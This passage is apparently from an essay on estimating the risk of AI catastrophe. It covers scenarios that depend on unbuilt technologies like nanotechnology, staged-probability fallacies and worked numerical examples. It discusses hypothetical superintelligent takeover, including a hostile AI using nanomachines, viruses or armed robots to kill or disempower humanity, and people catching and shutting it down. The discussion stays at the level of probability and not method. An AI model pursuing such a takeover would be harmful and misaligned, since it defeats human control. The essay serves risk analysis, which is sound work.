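The total risk also equals the risk without T plus P(T) times the gap between the risks with and without T. With a gap of 35 percentage points, raising P(T) by 10 points adds 3.5 points to the total. If the gap were 5 points, two people who disagreed completely about nanotechnology would still differ by at most 5 points in their estimates of AI risk.

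A sceptic who refutes a nanotechnology story and stops there assumes, usually without saying so, that there is no risk without nanotechnology. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against a similar omission. It separates existential outcomes that follow a specified catastrophe from those that don't, such as gradual disempowerment, and argues that leaving out the second group requires an explicit assumption that their probability is zero. Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they describe what an AI could do with a technology but forget to multiply by the probability that the technology will be available.

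The chemist's proof might also be wrong. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) applied the same kind of formula to flawed arguments. They imagined a report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the disaster if it is. The risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

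A reader might be 90 per cent sure of an argument that a technology, T, is impossible, and give T even odds if the argument fails. P(T) is then 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 per cent. Allowing for mistakes also lowers estimates close to 100 per cent, because an argument that AI will certainly kill everyone can be flawed too.

### Why P(T) has to assume superintelligence

In most threat models involving nanotechnology, an AI invents it. P(T) should therefore be the chance that a superintelligence could develop T, which may be much higher than the chance that people will build it unaided. Slow human progress lowers the two chances by different amounts.

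Suppose a reader in 1986 gave three possibilities about T the probabilities in the table. Forty years then pass without T. The reader thinks that if people were able to build T, there was a 30 per cent chance they would still not have done so by now.

| Possibility | Probability in 1986 | Chance of 40 years without T | Probability now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can build T | 30% | 100% | 38% |
| Only a superintelligence can build T | 40% | 100% | 51% |
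| People can build T unaided | 30% | 30% | 11% |

The chance that people can build T has fallen from 30 to 11 per cent. The chance that a superintelligence can build it has fallen only from 70 to 62 per cent, because the reader always thought T might be too hard for human engineers. If hardly anyone had tried to build T, 40 years without it would have been likely even if people could build it, and both figures would have fallen less.

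If people need a technology to build the first advanced AI, a claim about when AI will arrive can't assume that the AI will supply it. Kurzweil, for example, hoped that nanobots inside the brain would help scientists learn how to write intelligent software. That route depends on whether people could make the nanobots without a superintelligence, perhaps with help from weaker AI.

### When "AI will invent it" explains too much

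People can defend almost any claim that rests on an unbuilt technology by saying that a superintelligence would invent whatever it needed. If a critic objects that a nanofactory is too hard to build, a defender can answer that the AI would be a better engineer. The same answer works for mirror bacteria or anything else that physics allows, so it gives no reason to expect one of them rather than another. A superintelligence would be able to build more of what physics allows than people can, but it might not be able to build all of it.

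A claim that rests on an unbuilt technology should state the limits on experiments, materials and time. "A superintelligence could build nanotechnology" is too vague for a chemist to dispute. A more specific claim would be that a superintelligence could make a self-copying molecular machine within a year, using ten ordinary laboratories, chemicals already on sale and no more than 10,000 experiments. A chemist could then argue that the reactions need equipment those laboratories lack, or that 10,000 experiments would be too few.

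Each value of P(T) applies only to one set of limits. Someone might reasonably give nanotechnology an 80 per cent chance of arriving eventually, 30 per cent within ten years of superintelligence and 2 per cent within a week of it. A forecast that AI will use nanotechnology to take over within that week has to use the 2 per cent. People can easily defend the 80 per cent in an argument about physics and then mistakenly use it in a story about a sudden attack.

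An exchange about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows how stating the limits can help. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave a 20 per cent chance that a superintelligence would be unable to kill or disempower everyone, arguing that it might need experiments it couldn't run in secret, or that there might be no cheap technology that could do the job. Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that the AI would have money, human friends and access to laboratories. Listing these resources is useful because a critic can then ask how much those laboratories could do. Harms added that an AI without nanotechnology could use "robots with guns". This argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology, but it needs an estimate of when enough capable robots will exist.

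### What a missed date should change

Suppose an optimist gives T a 90 per cent chance of arriving by a certain date, a pessimist gives it 10 per cent, and a reader thinks either is equally likely to be right. The date passes and T has not arrived. That outcome had a 10 per cent chance if the optimist was right and a 90 per cent chance if the pessimist was. The probability that the optimist was right is now:

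(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.05 ÷ 0.50 = 0.10

The reader's confidence in the optimist should therefore fall from 50 to 10 per cent. If the optimist had given T a 50 per cent chance, that confidence would have fallen only to 36 per cent, because a failed forecast is weaker evidence against a forecaster who was less sure of it.

Optimists often respond to a missed date by choosing a later one. If this optimist gives T a 90 per cent chance of arriving in the next ten years, and the pessimist again gives 10 per cent, the reader should start from 10 per cent confidence in the optimist rather than return to even odds. A second miss would reduce it to about 1 per cent.

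Early forecasts of nanotechnology were mostly about when human engineers would build it, so the missed dates count much less against the view that a superintelligence could build it.

Forecasters can revise a forecast before the predicted date arrives. The AI Futures Project tentatively plans to update its forecasts every quarter and has told readers to expect changes in both directions. That is a good sign, because a forecaster whose dates always move later should have been able to predict the next delay and allow for it.

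### Too many details and too many stages

A detailed story can seem more likely than a simple one even though every added detail makes it less likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this mistake the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. The chance that two things both happen can't be greater than the chance that the less likely one does.

Tversky and Kahneman asked some forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although its scenario was only one way for relations to end. Tversky and Kahneman found the same mistake in both lay people and experts.

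In his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. The same question applies to stories about AI. A story in which an AI releases a virus, sells the cure and then builds robots must be less likely than the bare claim that AI takes control somehow. Readers who find the story convincing may therefore give the bare claim too high a probability.

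Breaking a claim into stages can make its probability seem too low, even though it is a natural way to guard against overestimating it. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as an example. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, by listing six stages that Trump needed to pass and giving each a 50 per cent chance. After Trump passed four of them, the same method implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74 per cent, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

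Yudkowsky blamed three habits. When forecasters imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded, they don't revise their later estimates enough, although a candidate who has passed four hard stages is probably stronger than they thought. They also overlook other routes that would make a stage unnecessary. And they avoid probabilities near 100 per cent, so a long enough list of stages makes anything look unlikely. Ten stages at 80 per cent each give a combined probability of about 11 per cent.

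Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would probably fail. Kaufman replied that each probability already assumed success at the earlier stages, and that one route was far more likely than any other. He also wanted to see how well staged estimates worked in more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. That is fair, since one surprising election doesn't show how often such estimates go wrong.

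However, even a careful forecaster can find it hard to adjust the odds of later steps to reflect the success of earlier ones. Another reader pointed out that Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3 per cent chance that a body would be frozen well and stay frozen. If that happened, cryonics would probably have become a large and successful industry, making it more likely that somebody would also learn to revive the bodies.

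Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the chance that AI would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They gave each of ten stages a probability, ranging from 16 to 95 per cent, and multiplied these to get 0.4 per cent. They admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argued that their estimates allowed for other routes and for success at earlier stages. For example, they assumed that a world on course for such AI would build chip factories much faster and face a higher risk of war.

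Whoever chooses the stages can push the estimate up or down. Bentham's Bulldog divided the case for AI catastrophe into five stages and estimated the risk at 2.6 per cent. One stage was a 60 per cent chance that people would catch a dangerous AI and shut it down. Harms pointed out that this stage has several steps of its own: the AI must do something alarming, people must notice, they must unite against it, they must win, and they must then keep the technology banned. If each step had an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all five would be 33 per cent instead of 60, and the risk of catastrophe would rise from 2.6 to 4.4 per cent.

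Using fewer stages doesn't remove the problem, because a short argument can hide how many things have to happen, as Joe Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He also treats his own staged estimate as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could occur even if some of his premises were false.

Forecasters can also misjudge how the stages affect each other. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne described four ways humanity might survive powerful AI. If each has a 50 per cent chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25 per cent. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objects that people would probably use AI to watch over other AI, which wouldn't work if nobody had managed to align it. Grossi therefore gives oversight only a 25 per cent chance of working once alignment has failed, which raises the chance of destruction to about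 9.4 per cent.

People who list many routes to disaster can make the reverse mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that adding up slightly exaggerated chances will make almost anything look likely. Ten routes at 10 per cent each add up to 100 per cent. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is actually 65 per cent, and it falls to 18 per cent if the true chance of each is 2 per cent.

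All these examples support multiplying the probabilities of the stages, as long as the forecaster also estimates the conclusion's probability directly as a check. If the two estimates are far apart, at least one needs rechecking.

### How "if" turns into "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought that writers on future technology often stopped treating their assumptions as assumptions. In *If and Then* (2007), he described sentences that start with a remote possibility and end with a consequence that seems to demand action now. One of his examples is the claim that if molecular manufacturing is achievable within 20 to 50 years, we need to prepare for an age of global abundance. The claim shifts readers' attention from whether molecular manufacturing will work to how to prepare for abundance.

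The same thing happens with AI. It may well be true that if a superintelligence had nanotechnology, it could kill everyone in a day, but someone who then plans mainly for a one-day attack has treated P(T) as 100 per cent.

Nordmann wanted writers to examine the "if" first. He contrasted speculation about human enhancement with the response to global warming, where the public and politicians had looked for evidence that the trend was real and then for ways to slow it. He also distinguished what the laws of nature allow from what people can build. Because ethical concern is limited, he argued, people shouldn't waste it on incredible futures while present technologies need attention. Richard Jones, the physicist who criticised Drexler's designs, discussed the argument sympathetically in *Against nanoethics* on Soft Machines.

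Nordmann's own examples show the danger of applying this too strictly. Bostrom had written in 2006 that anyone who pictured 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption, so people should consider that intelligent machines might be built within 50 years. Nordmann objected that a lack of proof against something doesn't make it as likely as not, and called the prospect "incredible". He was right about the logic, but Bostrom's advice was good, and people who rejected it would have lost years in which to prepare.

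Nordmann did allow one kind of forecast, based on the visions behind already funded research. Human-level AI easily passes that test today, because companies are spending heavily to build it. But a dangerous technology may pass only when there is little time left to make it safe.

Decisions often can't wait for good evidence. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price compares warnings about AI with those of the engineers who feared a disaster before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. The engineers had no large trials from which to calculate the risk. Price argues that people must use rough expert judgements in such cases, because doing nothing is also a choice.

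A reasonable position lies between Nordmann's and Price's. Grunwald, in *Explorative Nanophilosophy*, accepts speculation about future technologies if writers make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on. A writer for the Oxford Martin School adds that the more someone has to guess about a technology's features, the less they should base practical advice on it. Measures that would help against many dangers, such as being able to shut down a misbehaving AI, therefore need little evidence about nanotechnology, while a costly defence against one particular kind of nanomachine needs much more.

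### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Some people argue that discounting makes little difference when the whole future is at stake. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* quotes a calculation that gives a 0.01 per cent chance that the future could contain 10⁵² happy people, for an average of 10⁴⁸. Reducing extinction risk by one part in 10²⁰ would then be worth 10²⁸ lives, far more than any ordinary charity could save. Reflective Altruism criticises people for assigning such probabilities without giving substantial new arguments for them.

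The complaint is justified because nobody can measure a change in risk of one part in 10²⁰. Ord and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect a mistake in about one in a thousand simple calculations, so the chance that the estimate is wrong is far larger than the estimate.

It is also often unclear whether an action would reduce the risk or increase it. In 2000, a donor could have reasoned that paying for faster AI development had one chance in 10²⁰ of saving humanity from a nanotechnological war. But if faster development also had two chances in 10²⁰ of causing extinction through AI, the donation would have led to an expected loss of 10²⁸ lives, given the same stakes. The donor had no way to tell which probability was larger.

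Hansson (2004), in *Great Uncertainty*, calls an argument that draws a conclusion only from what could happen a "mere possibility argument". Hansson (2011), in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, proposes checking such an argument by first looking for possibilities that support the opposite conclusion, then seeing whether science can refute any of the possibilities or make them more specific. This check would have helped the donor, who would have had to consider what AI might do as well as what it might prevent.

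Price argues that this problem doesn't affect the case for taking AI risk seriously, because people who warn about AI claim probabilities far from tiny. That is true of AI risk as a whole, but it doesn't justify spending on every scenario within it. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10 per cent may still be able to justify a defence against one particular nanomachine only by multiplying a tiny probability by vast stakes.

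### A short procedure

A reader can check a claim that depends on an unbuilt technology in five steps:

1. State the conclusion, including any deadline, and name the technology.
2. Remove the technology and estimate how likely the conclusion still is.
3. State who would develop the technology, and the limits on experiments, materials and time. Estimate P(T) under those limits, allowing for missed dates and for how hard anyone has tried.
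4. Use the formula with the lowest and the highest reasonable values of P(T).
5. See whether the difference would change any decision.

One such claim is that a hostile superintelligence would use molecular machines to seize control within a month. The table compares this claim with a takeover within ten years, again using invented numbers. The example assumes that the superintelligence could order chemicals and hire laboratories but had no factories of its own. P(T) is the chance that the machines would be ready in time.

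| | Within a month | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with T | 50% | 50% |
| Risk without T | 1% | 15% |
| P(T) | 2–20% | 10–60% |
| Total risk | 2–11% | 19–36% |

Raising P(T) from its low value to its high value multiplies the one-month risk by more than five, but only about doubles the ten-year risk. On these numbers, governments should prepare for a slow takeover whatever they think of nanotechnology. But how much they should spend preparing for a sudden one depends heavily on whether an AI could design molecular machines that work with very little testing.

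Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work by 2043 at 0.4 per cent. Their forecast is a useful timeline claim to test, because some people might take it as a reason not to worry about AI before then. It depends on their estimates for three things that did not exist when they wrote: cheap, capable robots (60 per cent), computing cheap enough to run human-level AI for under $25 an hour (16 per cent), and a massive expansion of chip and power production (46 per cent). All three may be necessary for AI to do nearly all valuable work, much of which is physical.

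These three stages matter much less to whether a dangerous AI could exist. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that cost would be irrelevant if an AI only had to design a lethal virus or nanorobot once. Without the three stages, their remaining figures multiply to about 9 per cent, more than 20 times the original result. That is a rough estimate of the chance of a very capable AI that is expensive to run and has no robots.

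The limits in the third step differ between these technologies. In the online discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the forecasters pointed out that the first AGI can't help build the chips needed to train it. It could help design robots afterwards, and they allowed for that in their 60 per cent estimate.

The 16 per cent probability that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave to cheap computing depends on an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. They thought AGI would probably need a rate within a factor of 10,000 of that, so at least 10¹⁶. Estimates based on counting synapses and their signals range from 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁵, all below that minimum. Raising the 16 per cent to 80 per cent would increase their overall probability from 0.4 to 2 per cent.

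The deadline is still 17 years away, but AI has already advanced enough to justify higher figures than the original 60 and 40 per cent for the two software stages. If both were 90 per cent, the chance of an expensive AI without robots would rise from 9 to about 31 per cent. Someone planning for the replacement of nearly all human workers still needs to estimate when cheap robots will arrive, but someone planning for a dangerous AI should use the higher range.
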